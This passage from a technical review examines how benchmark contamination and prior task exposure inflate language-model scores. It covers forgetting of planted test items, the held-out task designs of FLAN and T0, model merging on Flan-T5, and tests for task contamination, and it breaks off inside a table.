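These shares are low given that each adapter trained on each of its pairings 64 times, 32 times in each of two formats. But the experiment applied the adapters at only 28 to 44 per cent of full strength, and the gains would probably have been larger without that reduction. The size of the gains is specific to this setup, so the stronger conclusion is that exposure raised the score in all four cases.

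The gains in *LeakScale* persisted after rewording, unlike those on MATH, because the reworded tasks keep the original key and the model can still use it to look up the answer.

### Forgetting during further training

In most real pretraining runs, the model trains on a lot more text after it sees a benchmark item. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) planted questions from seven benchmarks, including BoolQ from SuperGLUE, in the training data and held out 10,000 questions for comparison. The table below gives the accuracy, in per cent, of models they each trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio known as Chinchilla-optimal.

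| Parameters | Held-out questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

Four copies were enough to add 15 points in the larger models. Longer training greatly reduced the effect. When Bordt and colleagues trained the smallest model on 15 times the Chinchilla amount, 12 copies no longer made a measurable difference. In another run, they planted all the copies early and continued with fresh text for five times the Chinchilla amount, after which even questions that had appeared 144 times had no advantage.

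A larger model behaved similarly. Adding four copies of four benchmarks to the training data of a partly trained OLMo-7B raised its accuracy by 17 points on average. After 13 per cent of its remaining training, 87 per cent of that gain had disappeared.

One reason is weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. If γ is the learning rate and λ the decay setting, the share of an early update that remains after later steps is the product of all the factors

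(1 − γλ)

for those steps. By this calculation, the direct contribution of the first 40 per cent of OLMo-7B's training had vanished by the end. In the experiments forgetting was faster than the formula predicts, so new text must also overwrite old information in other ways.

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the contamination test while retraining OLMo-2-1B on 210 billion tokens. Four copies of each benchmark example raised scores by about one point, and 144 copies raised them by 19, so forgetting is not always complete when the copies are spread over the whole run.

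The timing of exposure affects how much of it lasts. Bordt and colleagues found the most overfitting on questions spread evenly through training. Forgetting also stalled when later training repeated the same 100 million tokens instead of using new text. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) planted test items in the training data of models with one and eight billion parameters. At the end of pretraining, the one-billion-parameter model showed no measurable memorization of items that appeared only in the first quarter, and more memorization of items from the last quarter than of items spread over the whole run.

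This seems to contradict Magar and Schwartz's finding that early examples produce the most exploitation, but they tested after fine-tuning and the newer experiments on forgetting did not. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (Kocyigit and Yildirim, 2026) shows why that difference could matter. Kocyigit and Yildirim continued the pretraining of four Qwen and Gemma models on 25 billion tokens, with five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test sets in the first two billion. By the end, the contaminated models did about as well as clean models trained the same way. After both were trained on the benchmarks' clean training splits, a gap of two to four points appeared between them in almost every comparison.

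So a model can seem to have forgotten a benchmark until further training restores the memory. But the evidence for any one model is weak. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, and at 50 per cent accuracy the margin of error that Kocyigit and Yildirim use is about 3.8 points either way, without counting variation between training runs. The main evidence is that the gaps go in the same direction across models and tasks.

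Their experiment is unusual in comparing two ways of adapting the same contaminated model: supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. Except in the smallest model, contamination raised the score more after fine-tuning than after GRPO. After GRPO, the contaminated models also did better than clean ones on related benchmarks whose items had not been planted, so some of the gain after GRPO may reflect real skill.

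### From planted test items to T5's training splits

These experiments mostly plant test examples in the training data, whereas the original T5 trained on the GLUE and SuperGLUE training splits. Any benefit to T5 therefore comes mainly from learning a general skill or the answer format, rather than from memorizing test answers.

Exploitation, as Magar and Schwartz define it, does not include this benefit. Their corpus contained the labelled training set as well as the seen test items, so any general skill the model learned from it would help on seen and unseen examples alike. Subtracting one score from the other cancels that improvement, so measured exploitation could be zero even if task exposure had raised both scores by ten points.

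The results on forgetting do not establish whether T5 retains individual examples either. By the earlier estimate, T5 Base was trained on each labelled example about 300 times, but it was also trained on about 4,500 tokens per parameter. That ratio is far higher than in any of these experiments, which suggests that T5 Base may retain little of any single example. The 11B checkpoint was trained on each example only about 15 times, but it had only about 90 tokens per parameter, and larger models memorize more from each copy.

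A model can forget individual examples and still retain the skill they taught. T5 trained on labelled examples until the end of pretraining, so it had no long final stretch of unlabelled text in which to forget the tasks. Even if it forgot a particular MNLI pair, it soon saw thousands of others that required the same judgement.

Wei and colleagues tested general benefit more directly by comparing contaminated and clean models on items that neither had seen. Planting other items from the same benchmark produced small gains on PopQA and some versions of HellaSwag, but otherwise it did not help, and on WinoGrande it lowered accuracy. The more often a model had seen a WinoGrande item as a multiple-choice question, the worse it did when the same item appeared as a sentence with a gap.

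This result is only weak evidence that task exposure is harmless, because all the planted text, including biographies and book passages, made up at most 0.08 per cent of the training tokens. By the earlier estimate, labelled examples were about 61 per cent of the sequences for T5 Base and 3 per cent for the 11B model. Wei and colleagues also suspect that their models saw too few examples to learn the tasks.

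A heavier dose of more varied examples can help on new items. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) compares models fine-tuned on clean data, on material related to half of a benchmark's items, and on exact copies of that half. These are the accuracies, in per cent, at the heavier of two training settings:

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Half used for contamination | Other half |
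|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | Clean | 52.5 | 51.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Related items | 69.4 | 62.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Exact items | 75.5 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Clean | 60.4 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Related items | 73.6 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Exact items | 99.2 | 65.6 |

Related items raised accuracy on the other half by about 11 points for Olmo and 10 for Qwen. Exact copies gave Olmo no such benefit and gave Qwen a smaller one. The training splits in T5's mixture were more like the related items than the exact copies, since they contained many different examples of each task. But Olmo and Qwen were fine-tuned on the items shortly before the test, so the gains may be larger than those from exposure spread through pretraining.

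Measuring T5's kind of exposure directly requires a model trained on other examples of the task but not on its test items. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) uses this design with GPT-2 Large. It splits each dataset into equal training, in-domain and test parts, continues pretraining a model on the in-domain part, and compares that model with models trained on the test items.

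The design would also have to cover several transfer methods. The comparison by Kocyigit and Yildirim covers fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but no method that trains only a prompt. *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) includes LoRA, prefix tuning and prompt tuning, but does not use planted benchmark items. The prediction that prompt tuning gains the most from exposure therefore still rests on the comparisons between T5 checkpoints and on the theory of prompts.

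Planted examples can also help correct a contaminated score. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose that developers deliberately insert some test items at known rates and use them to learn how memorized items behave. For each test item *i*, let y_i be 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if not. Let p_i be the estimated probability that the item was in the training data, and c_i the estimated chance that the model would have answered correctly without having seen it. One of their corrected scores is the average over all items of

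p_i c_i + (1 − p_i) y_i

A correct answer with p = 0.9 and c = 0.5 would count as 0.55 instead of 1. Ten known examples were often enough to calibrate the estimate of p. The estimate worked poorly for items the model had seen once, with an area under the ROC curve (AUC) between 0.52 and 0.56, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For items seen at least 64 times, the AUC was 0.98 or higher.

Wei and colleagues correct only for the planted items and count any benefit to other items as real generalization. If its estimates were perfect, their method would not change the original T5's score on a GLUE development set, because Google did not train the model on the development items.

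## Keeping whole tasks out of training: FLAN, T0 and their successors

Keeping the evaluated kind of task out of training altogether is a more direct remedy for task exposure than correcting scores afterwards. Two papers from autumn 2021, on the models FLAN and T0, made this standard practice. Both are about instruction tuning, in which developers rewrite labelled datasets as plain-language requests and fine-tune a model on them together. They then test the model zero-shot, giving it the request without any solved examples.

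### FLAN: a separate model for each held-out cluster

FLAN started from LaMDA-PT, a Google model with 137 billion parameters trained only on ordinary text. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) grouped 62 datasets into twelve clusters, such as inference, reading comprehension and translation, and wrote ten request templates for each dataset. They counted a dataset as unseen only if the training data contained nothing from its cluster, whereas some earlier work had left out only the dataset itself.

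"Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" tests FLAN on RTE using a version trained without RTE, CB, MNLI, QNLI or any other inference dataset. That version could still learn from BoolQ. The version tested on BoolQ was trained without reading comprehension datasets but could learn from RTE. FLAN is thus a family of models, and each score comes from a version that had not trained on that kind of task.

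Zero-shot FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when it used the template that did best on the development set. Choosing a template this way takes labelled examples, so the average over all templates is a fairer measure. On that average, instruction tuning raised the score on CB from 42.9 to 64.1 and on RTE from 73.3 to 78.3, but barely changed the scores on BoolQ and COPA. On ReCoRD, FLAN scored 67.8 and GPT-3 90.2. Wei and colleagues found that instruction tuning helps little when a task already amounts to continuing a text.

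### Soft prompts for a held-out task

Wei and colleagues also tuned a soft prompt of ten vectors for each SuperGLUE task, using a version of FLAN trained without the task's cluster. The table compares the resulting scores with those from prompts they tuned for LaMDA-PT, and with the zero-shot scores.

| Task | Zero-shot, LaMDA-PT | Zero-shot, FLAN | 32 examples, LaMDA-PT | 32 examples, FLAN | All examples, LaMDA-PT | All examples, FLAN |
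|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 81.0 | 80.2 | 55.5 | 77.5 | 82.8 | 86.3 |
| CB | 42.9 | 64.1 | 55.4 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 98.2 |
| COPA | 90.0 | 90.6 | 87.0 | 91.0 | 90.0 | 94.0 |
| MultiRC | 60.0 | 74.5 | 65.4 | 76.8 | 78.6 | 83.4 |
| RTE | 73.3 | 78.3 | 52.4 | 83.0 | 82.0 | 91.7 |
| Average of all eight tasks | – | – | 63.8 | 78.1 | 79.2 | 87.4 |

FLAN was trained on plenty of labelled data but none of the kind evaluated, so this experiment helps to separate the effect of training on a task from that of training to answer requests in general. Soft prompts tuned on FLAN scored 14 points higher than those tuned on LaMDA-PT with 32 examples, and 8 points higher with the full training sets. Some of the advantage of soft prompts on the original T5 probably also comes from general training in answering requests.

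With prompts tuned on 32 examples, LaMDA-PT scored 21 points lower on RTE and 26 points lower on BoolQ than it did zero-shot with hand-written prompts. The frozen model could evidently do better, but training did not find the right prompt. On FLAN, 32 examples were enough to find a good prompt. Wei and colleagues report no full fine-tuning of either model, so we can't tell whether instruction tuning helps soft prompts more than it helps full fine-tuning.

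### T0: one model with four kinds of task held out

BigScience, an open research project, trained a single model, T0, instead. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) kept four kinds of task out of its training: inference, coreference (the pronoun puzzles), sentence completion and word senses. They also left out every dataset on which Brown and colleagues had tested GPT-3, to compare the two models fairly.

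T0 starts from the LM-adapted T5.1.1 checkpoint with 11 billion parameters. This matters because the original T5 had already trained on the tasks that T0 was meant to hold out.

T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets, with about a sixteenth of the parameters. Sanh and colleagues reported the median over many prompt wordings and chose the checkpoint by its score on the training tasks, so no labels from the held-out tasks influenced either choice. They also released T0+, which adds GPT-3's evaluation datasets to the training data, and T0++, which also adds all of SuperGLUE except RTE and CB. An asterisk marks the tasks on which T0++ trained.

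| Task | LM-adapted T5.1.1 | T0 | T0++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB | 33.9 | 78.6 | 83.9 |
| RTE | 51.8 | 81.2 | 84.8 |
| COPA | 55.0 | 90.8 | 93.8* |
| WSC | 57.7 | 64.4 | 69.7* |
| WiC | 50.2 | 57.2 | 70.0* |

Held-out scores also depend on which other tasks are in the training mixture. None of the three T0 models was trained on natural language inference, but T0+ scored only 65.0 on RTE, lower than the other two.

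The two designs protect different parts of GLUE and SuperGLUE:

| Tasks | FLAN version used for the test | T0 | T0++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE, CB, MNLI, QNLI | no inference data | no inference data | no inference data |
| COPA, WSC, WiC | nothing from the cluster | nothing of that kind | trained on them |
| BoolQ, MultiRC, ReCoRD | nothing from the cluster | other question answering only | trained on them |
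| SST-2 | no sentiment data | trained on largely the same sentences | trained on largely the same sentences |
| MRPC, QQP | no paraphrase data | trained on them | trained on them |

Five of SuperGLUE's eight tasks are new to T0 in the strict sense. The other three, BoolQ, MultiRC and ReCoRD, are new datasets, but T0 had a lot of practice in answering questions. CoLA and STS-B are not in the training data of T0 or T0++. SST-2 is not included under its own name, but both models trained on Rotten Tomatoes, the collection of film-review sentences on which SST-2 is based.

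### What the developers checked

Holding out a task in instruction tuning does not remove its test items from the web text used in pretraining, so the FLAN and T0 teams checked for those separately. Wei and colleagues used the overlap search from the GPT-3 paper. On RTE, FLAN scored 84.2 on the clean examples, those with no detected overlap, and 84.1 on the whole set. On BoolQ, it scored 76.3 on the clean examples and 76.5 on the whole set.

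That is reassuring for these two tasks, but the same check is nearly useless for some others, because FLAN scored so low on them that any benefit from memorisation could easily be hidden. The check used a single template, with which FLAN scored 4.6 on ReCoRD, compared with 67.8 in the main results. On WinoGrande it scored 39.4, below the 50 expected from guessing.

Sanh and colleagues searched C4 for exact runs of 16 tokens from the test items, then read the matches. They found one match among CB's 250 items and four among WSC's 146. For RTE, 5.2 per cent of the hypotheses matched, mostly short facts such as "Paris is the capital of France". WiC had only 20 matches among its 1,400 items, a far smaller share than Elazar and colleagues later found in C4, probably because many WiC snippets are shorter than 16 tokens.

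### T-Few: a few-shot comparison on held-out tasks

T0's held-out tasks made it possible to test few-shot methods on tasks that the model had not trained on. Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, used nine of these datasets, including RTE, CB, COPA, WSC and WiC, with 20 to 70 labelled examples each. Their recipe, T-Few, freezes T0 and trains vectors that rescale its internal values, a method they call (IA)³. In an attention layer it works like this:

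softmax(Q (l_k ⊙ Kᵀ) / √d) (l_v ⊙ V)

Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values, and ⊙ multiplies each component by the matching number in l_k or l_v. l_k and l_v start as all ones, so they initially leave the model unchanged. A third vector rescales the feed-forward layer. Because l_k changes how much each component of a key counts, it can alter the attention that one input word gets relative to another, which a prefix cannot do within a single layer.

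T-Few averaged 72.4 per cent, and T0 averaged 66.9 zero-shot, without further training. The labelled examples therefore added 5.5 points to the score T0 already had. GPT-3 scored 66.6 with the examples in its prompt, and LM-adapted T5.1.1 scored 49.6.

Liu and colleagues developed the T-Few recipe on the same nine datasets, using the smaller T0-3B, so these figures may be slightly inflated. RAFT is a stricter test, with 11 practical classification tasks, 50 training examples for each and hidden test labels. The unchanged recipe scored 75.8 on RAFT, above the human baseline of 73.5.

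Liu and colleagues also compared (IA)³ with nine other parameter-efficient methods on T0-3B. Only (IA)³ beat full fine-tuning. Compacter did not, although it had on the original T5, and prompt tuning never reached a reasonable accuracy. The team suspects that its results differ from earlier ones because it used a different model and different datasets.

Prior exposure would produce this pattern, since Compacter did well on a model that had been trained on the tasks and worse on one that had not. But it is not the only explanation. Prompt tuning also failed with 32 examples on T5-XXL in experiments by Gu and colleagues, while it succeeded with 32 on the much larger FLAN. Liu and colleagues noticed that prompt tuning's validation score fluctuated wildly during training, which also suggests an optimisation problem.

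### RTE under another name

Deciding which tasks are of the same kind takes judgement. If two sentences mean the same thing, each implies the other, so every pair labelled as a paraphrase in QQP or MRPC is in effect also an example of entailment. Wei and colleagues therefore removed the paraphrase datasets from training whenever they tested inference.

Sanh and colleagues disagreed and kept these datasets in T0's training. They argue that inference, unlike paraphrase, only has to hold in one direction. One of them read through RTE and ANLI, a harder inference set, and found almost no entailment pairs that were also paraphrases. They also cite an earlier experiment in which training on QQP before RTE lowered the RTE score. Neither group measured how these datasets affected inference scores in its own model. T0 did better than FLAN on RTE and CB but worse on ANLI, so comparing the two models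 does not settle the question.

An experiment in *ExT5* gives better evidence of a leak. Aribandi, Tay and colleagues (2021) pretrained T5 models on web text mixed with 107 labelled tasks. In one run, they left SuperGLUE out of the mixture, pretrained a Large model for 200,000 steps and then fully fine-tuned it on SuperGLUE. It averaged 85.3, compared with 83.8 for a model pretrained on web text alone.

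Nearly all of that gain came from WSC (4.8 points), RTE (4.0) and MultiRC (2.8 when its two metrics are averaged). The mixture also includes WinoGrande, which is closely related to WSC, and Eraser MultiRC, another version of MultiRC. RTE itself is part of GLUE, and Aribandi and colleagues count 949,101 GLUE examples, exactly the total for GLUE's training sets with RTE included and WNLI left out. If they removed only the datasets listed under SuperGLUE, the model still trained on RTE. T5's leave-one-out runs probably had the same problem.

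The gains are only five more correct answers on WSC and eleven on RTE, so they are weak evidence about the size of the leak. But they show why anyone holding out a task needs to search the whole mixture for the task's examples, not just its name.

### How the protection expires

A task held out from one checkpoint is no longer held out once someone trains a later checkpoint on it. T0 was not trained on WiC, but T0++ was, and the WiC score rose from 57.2 to 70.0. Sanh and colleagues marked such scores as no longer zero-shot. A later paper that tunes a prompt for WiC on T0++ would have the same problem as one that uses the original T5, because both checkpoints were already trained on the task.

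Scores can rise sharply after a model trains on a task, though not always because it has learned the skill being tested. On HellaSwag, a sentence-completion task, T0 scored 33.7, while T0+, which had trained on HellaSwag, scored 85.8. But T0 reached 57.9 when Sanh and colleagues removed the instructions from the prompt, so changing the format eliminated nearly half of the apparent gain.

ExT5's full mixture includes the training data of both GLUE and SuperGLUE, and Aribandi and colleagues report results separately for tasks inside and outside the mixture. ExT5 has the same architecture and amount of pretraining as T5.1.1, so it is a cleaner test of exposure than the original T5. After full fine-tuning, ExT5 led T5.1.1 on SuperGLUE by 3.8 points at Base, 2.0 at Large, 0.7 at XL and 0.4 at XXL.

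The gain at Base is larger than expected from the experiments by Raffel and colleagues. Some of it may be chance. Over 40 per cent of it comes from COPA alone, where the score rose from 60 to 73, but a web-text model that Aribandi and colleagues trained with smaller batches scored 72 on the same task. With those smaller batches, the labelled mixture raised the average by only 0.2 points.

Still, full fine-tuning may gain more from exposure than the earlier estimate of a point or less. SadraeiJavaeri and colleagues compared the two T5 checkpoints on six SuperGLUE tasks, and the SuperPos soft prompt scored 8.0 points higher on the exposed one. Full fine-tuning gained 4.7 points on the same tasks from ExT5's mixture. Exposure would then favour the soft prompt by about three points, rather than the roughly seven expected if full fine-tuning gains only one. ExT5's mixture is much broader than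 T5's, so the true figure could well lie between three and seven.

Flan-T5 matters more in practice because many later papers start from it. *Transformer models* (2023), a catalogue of language models, lists 1,836 tasks from four collections in Flan-T5's instruction tuning. One collection, Muffin, grew out of FLAN's datasets, so Flan-T5 was trained together on the clusters that Wei and colleagues had held out one at a time. The catalogue gives the Base size as 250 million parameters, which fits T5.1.1 and not the original T5, so the exposure came from the instruction tuning.

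EleutherAI calls BoolQ and RTE "held-in" tasks for models tuned on the public Flan data, although FLAN's developers had held out both and T0's developers had held out RTE. Flan-T5's developers told EleutherAI that they had not released all of the tuning data, so outsiders cannot list everything Flan-T5 has seen.

### Merging Flan-T5 models on GLUE

Model-merging research continued to use Flan-T5 with GLUE in 2025 and 2026. Merging combines the weights of several fine-tuned copies of a model into a single model. Task arithmetic, a common baseline, adds up the changes that fine-tuning made to each copy's weights, scales the sum and adds it to the weights the copies started from. Many papers take their fine-tuned copies from FusionBench, a public benchmark for merging.

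Flan-T5 had already trained on tasks like these, so readers need to know its score before any fine-tuning or merging. *Null-Space Filtering for Data-Free Continual Model Merging* (2025) gives this score in an appendix, and *FeatCal* (2026) includes it in its results table. Both label the model "pre-trained", which hides its instruction tuning. The task arithmetic scores below come from *EvoGM* (2026), and all the scores are for Flan-T5 Base.

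| Task | Untouched | Task arithmetic | Fine-tuned separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 69.1 | 69.1 | 75.0 |
| MNLI | 56.5 | 62.7 | 83.4 |
| MRPC | 76.2 | 79.4 | 87.5 |
| QNLI | 88.4 | 89.8 | 91.5 |
| QQP | 82.1 | 83.9 | 85.4 |
| RTE | 80.1 | 81.2 | 85.9 |
| SST-2 | 91.2 | 91.7 | 93.6 |
| STS-B | 62.2 | 73.2 | 88.7 |
| Average | 75.7 | 78.9 | 86.4 |

Task arithmetic reaches 91 per cent of the average for separate fine-tuning, which sounds impressive until one sees that the untouched model reaches 88 per cent. The share of the improvement that survives merging is a better measure:

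(78.9 − 75.7) / (86.4 − 75.7) = 30 per cent

The method introduced in *FeatCal* averages 85.2, which preserves 89 per cent by the same formula. It leads task arithmetic by about 6 points on raw scores but preserves three times as much. High starting scores make merging methods look more alike than they are, as prior exposure did for prompt methods on the original T5.

However, a high score from an untouched checkpoint does not always reflect knowledge of the task. On CoLA, a model can score 69.1 by labelling every sentence acceptable, and *STAR* (2025) leaves CoLA out because the model tends to give the same answer each time. Exposure does not guarantee a high score either. Flan-T5 had very probably trained on MNLI, which was among FLAN's datasets, yet it scored only 56.5 on it, perhaps because the prompt's wording was unfamiliar.

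*Model Merging as Probabilistic Inference in Fine-Tuning Parameter Space* (2026) attributes the limited room for improvement on GLUE to the strong multitask ability of pretrained text-generation models. For Flan-T5, earlier training on the same tasks is a simpler explanation. The ten baselines that *GRAM* (2026) lists for GLUE are all merging methods, so the comparison ranks these methods but does not show how much any of them improves Flan-T5.

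T0-3B is a suitable base model for this work because it has properly held-out tasks. *Fine-Grained Model Merging via Modular Expert Recombination* (2026) trains (IA)³ modules for T0-3B on eleven datasets and then merges them. The number suggests that these are the eleven datasets Sanh and colleagues held out. If so, T0-3B had not previously trained on any of them.

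## Few-shot scores on old datasets, and giving every model the same task training

Developers can hold a task out only if they control all of a model's training. Many few-shot claims are about models whose training data outsiders cannot inspect. In *Task Contamination*, Changmao Li and Jeffrey Flanigan look for signs that such models had already been trained on the tasks used to test them. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) train every model on the task before comparing them, instead of trying to find out which model had trained on what.

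### Four tests for earlier training

Li and Flanigan tested five versions of GPT-3 and seven open models on 16 classification datasets. Nine of the datasets come from GLUE or SuperGLUE and were public by 2019, including RTE, CB, COPA, WiC and BoolQ from SuperGLUE. The other seven came out between 2021 and 2023.

The most direct test is to search the training data for examples of the task. This was practical only for Alpaca and Vicuna, two versions of Meta's LLaMA fine-tuned on small sets of chatbot answers. Li and Flanigan searched for words such as "entailment" and read the matches. They found 33 examples of the RTE task in Vicuna's data, and Vicuna scored 10.6 points higher than LLaMA on RTE. The fine-tuned model gained an average of 10.0 points across the five cases where they found more than one example of a task, and lost an average of 2.3 points across the 18 where they searched and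 found none. Individual results vary a lot, though. Vicuna lost 23.2 points on CB, which is also an entailment task, and Alpaca gained 24.2 on a dataset with no examples in its training data.

Li and Flanigan also asked the models to write training examples for each task. The GPT-3 model text-davinci-003 could do this for all five SuperGLUE tasks. But they accepted any example of the task, even if it matched nothing in the real dataset. This is weak evidence that a model has seen the training data, because a capable model could make up an entailment example from the task description alone. Failing the test also doesn't show that a base model hasn't seen the data, since it may simply fail to follow the request.

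Membership inference checks whether a model reproduces specific items. Li and Flanigan used Spider, a dataset of questions to translate into database queries, and left the table and column names out of the prompt. If a model still wrote the exact reference query, they concluded it had seen that query before. Models with more exact matches also did better on the task, with a reported correlation of 0.88. However, a better model would both write more correct queries and guess more of the obvious names. Li and Flanigan say they cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from contamination.

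The last test compares datasets by release date, since a model cannot have trained on a dataset that did not exist when its developers collected its training data. This can reveal exposure that the other tests miss, but old and new datasets may differ in other ways.

### Old datasets against new ones

The 12 models and 16 datasets make 192 pairs. In 136 of them, the dataset was older than the model's training data, and in 56 it was newer. For each pair, Li and Flanigan checked whether the model beat the majority baseline, the score from always giving the most common answer. Models beat it significantly more often on the older datasets.

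They then set aside five of the 56 newer pairs because the model could write examples of the task. The model beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin in only one of the remaining 51, with or without examples in the prompt. The newer test sets have between 229 and 2,000 questions, more than CB's 56 or COPA's 100, so small samples are not the main reason so few results were significant.

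These are the few-shot scores of five of the models on the SuperGLUE tasks:

| Task | Majority baseline | davinci (original GPT-3) | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-003 | LLaMA 7B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 52.7 | 50.5 | 65.0 | 85.6 | 48.0 | 71.8 |
| CB | 50.0 | 50.0 | 80.4 | 78.6 | 71.4 | 53.6 |
| COPA | 55.0 | 47.0 | 83.0 | 96.0 | 69.0 | 72.0 |
| WiC | 50.0 | 51.1 | 55.6 | 66.5 | 50.5 | 52.4 |
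| BoolQ | 62.2 | 55.8 | 79.5 | 88.4 | 77.8 | 76.0 |

Li and Flanigan's scores for the original GPT-3 are surprisingly low, at 47 on COPA and 50 on CB. Brown and colleagues reported 92 and 82 in their main few-shot results. The scoring method probably explains the gap. Brown and colleagues compared the probabilities that GPT-3 gave to the possible answers, whereas Li and Flanigan let the model write its answer. Without examples in the prompt, LLaMA scored 2.2 on one of the newer datasets, where always giving the most common answer would score 50.7, so its low score must come mainly from answers in the wrong form.

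The majority-baseline result therefore does not show that the models were unable to make the judgements the new datasets require. It is still consistent with task contamination, because training on a task also teaches the form of the answer.

Leaving out the five pairs also removes some of the best results on new tasks. Three of the pairs are GPT-3 models on FOMC, a dataset of central-bank statements, where each model beat the baseline by at least 12 points in one of the two settings. Li and Flanigan suspect contamination here because the creators of FOMC had tested it on GPT-3 before releasing it. This could happen because, as Sainz and colleagues explain, companies have an incentive to study what users submit and retrain their models on tasks the models do badly. But the models may also just have been good at the task. Counting all five pairs would change the result from 1 of 51 to 4 of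 56, still very low.

### Are the newer datasets harder?

If newer datasets were harder, models would do worse on them even without contamination. To guard against this, Li and Flanigan left out tasks known to be hard for language models, such as the mathematics problems in GSM8K. They also compared the release dates of the remaining datasets with the scores of fine-tuned models and found no relationship (R² = 0.001). The majority baseline is also no harder to beat on the newer datasets, where it averages 53.4, compared with 55.1 on the older ones.

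This check works well for difficulty after training, but few-shot tests also depend on how easily a model can infer what the labels mean from a short description. A fine-tuned model learns this from many examples. "Hawkish" and "dovish" may be easy to learn through fine-tuning but harder to understand from a prompt than "yes" and "no".

Li and Flanigan also consider whether instruction tuning, rather than contamination, explains the improvement of later GPT-3 models. They reject this because text-davinci-002 did better than text-davinci-001 on the old datasets but worse on the new ones. However, it did worse on the new datasets only without examples in the prompt, where the average fell from 46.0 to 40.8. With examples, the average rose from 47.9 to 53.4, which weakens their argument, although contamination could explain part of the rise because three of the seven new datasets were public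 before text-davinci-002's data collection ended.

### Later comparisons by date

More recent comparisons by date have found smaller differences. *ReasoningWeekly* (2025) tested models on weekly puzzles and found no significant difference in scores between puzzles published before and after December 2024 (p = 0.129). The reported statistics are consistent with a comparison of only nine models, which is too few to rule out a moderate effect.

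In *FIRE-Bench*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to rediscover the findings of published machine-learning papers. To address the objection about difficulty, they grouped the tasks by difficulty as well as by date, and found no strong evidence of systematic contamination. But the main set has only 30 tasks, so each group is small.

These results do not contradict Li and Flanigan, because a new puzzle in an old series is a new item in an existing task. A model may have trained on hundreds of earlier puzzles, and that could help it with the latest one. Even a small amount of such training can help with unseen items. In the lighter of the two settings in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, training on material related to half of a benchmark raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the other half from 53.8 to 59.0.

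*CoreEval* (2025) updates old datasets, including RTE, with recent facts, which makes memorised answers less useful. This seems needed, since RTE scores were among those that rose most when the researchers deliberately contaminated models. But the task in the updated RTE is still to judge whether one text implies another, so a model trained on the original would keep any skill it had learned there.

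### Counting the labels behind a few-shot score

Suppose a paper reports a "16-shot" result on RTE from the original T5. Google had already trained that model on RTE's 2,500 training examples, so the result used at least 2,500 labels. The 16 examples often come from the same training split, in which case none of them was new to the model. The Base model had also seen each training example hundreds of times. Its score is very weak evidence of how well a method learns from 16 examples.

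The count looks quite different for other starting points:

| Starting model | RTE labels used before | Labels added | Total for RTE | Labels from other inference datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM-adapted T5.1.1 | none known | 16 | 16 | none known |
| T0 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Original T5 | 2,500 | 16 | 2,516 | about 498,000 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | unknown | 16 | at least 16 | unknown |

The last column matters because MNLI, QNLI and CB require much the same judgement as RTE. T0 has no labels in that column, so T-Few's few-shot results on T0 are much closer to what "few-shot" suggests. T0 was still trained on many labelled examples of other tasks, and papers should report those examples too.

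*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) illustrates the difference with school mathematics. A model that has seen three problems of a certain kind may have to reason through the fourth, but after 10,000 it may solve the next one by following a familiar pattern.

When a model's training history is unknown, it helps to report its score without examples as well as its few-shot score. On the five SuperGLUE tasks, text-davinci-003 averaged 79.8 with no examples and 83.0 with a few. The examples added 3.2 points, some of which may come from recognizing a familiar task, and the rest of the score came from earlier training of some kind. With the original GPT-3, examples raised the BoolQ score from 19.6 to 55.8, which was still below the majority baseline, so the model may have learned little more from them than to answer "yes" or "no".

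### Training on the test task

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues define "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about the evaluation tasks during training. Developers may add instruction data to pretraining, rewrite web text as questions and answers, or choose training data by its effect on benchmark scores. None of these practices requires the test items or even the benchmark's training split. Training on the test task therefore differs from test-set contamination, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider it acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

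To measure its effect, they tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters on MMLU and GSM8K. They divided the models at November 2023, when developers began to report such practices more often, and fitted this equation to the scores:

A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

*A* is accuracy, *C* is the computation used in pretraining and *r* is the accuracy expected from guessing. Below a threshold, *c*, models score at chance. Above it, accuracy rises steadily with log *C*, at a rate set by α. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average advantage of a newer model over an older one with the same pretraining computation.

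They then fine-tuned every model on the same data and fitted the equation again. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics examples. The advantage almost disappeared, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report in the 2025 version of their paper:

| Comparison | MMLU, before | MMLU, after | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after |
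|---|---|---|---|---|
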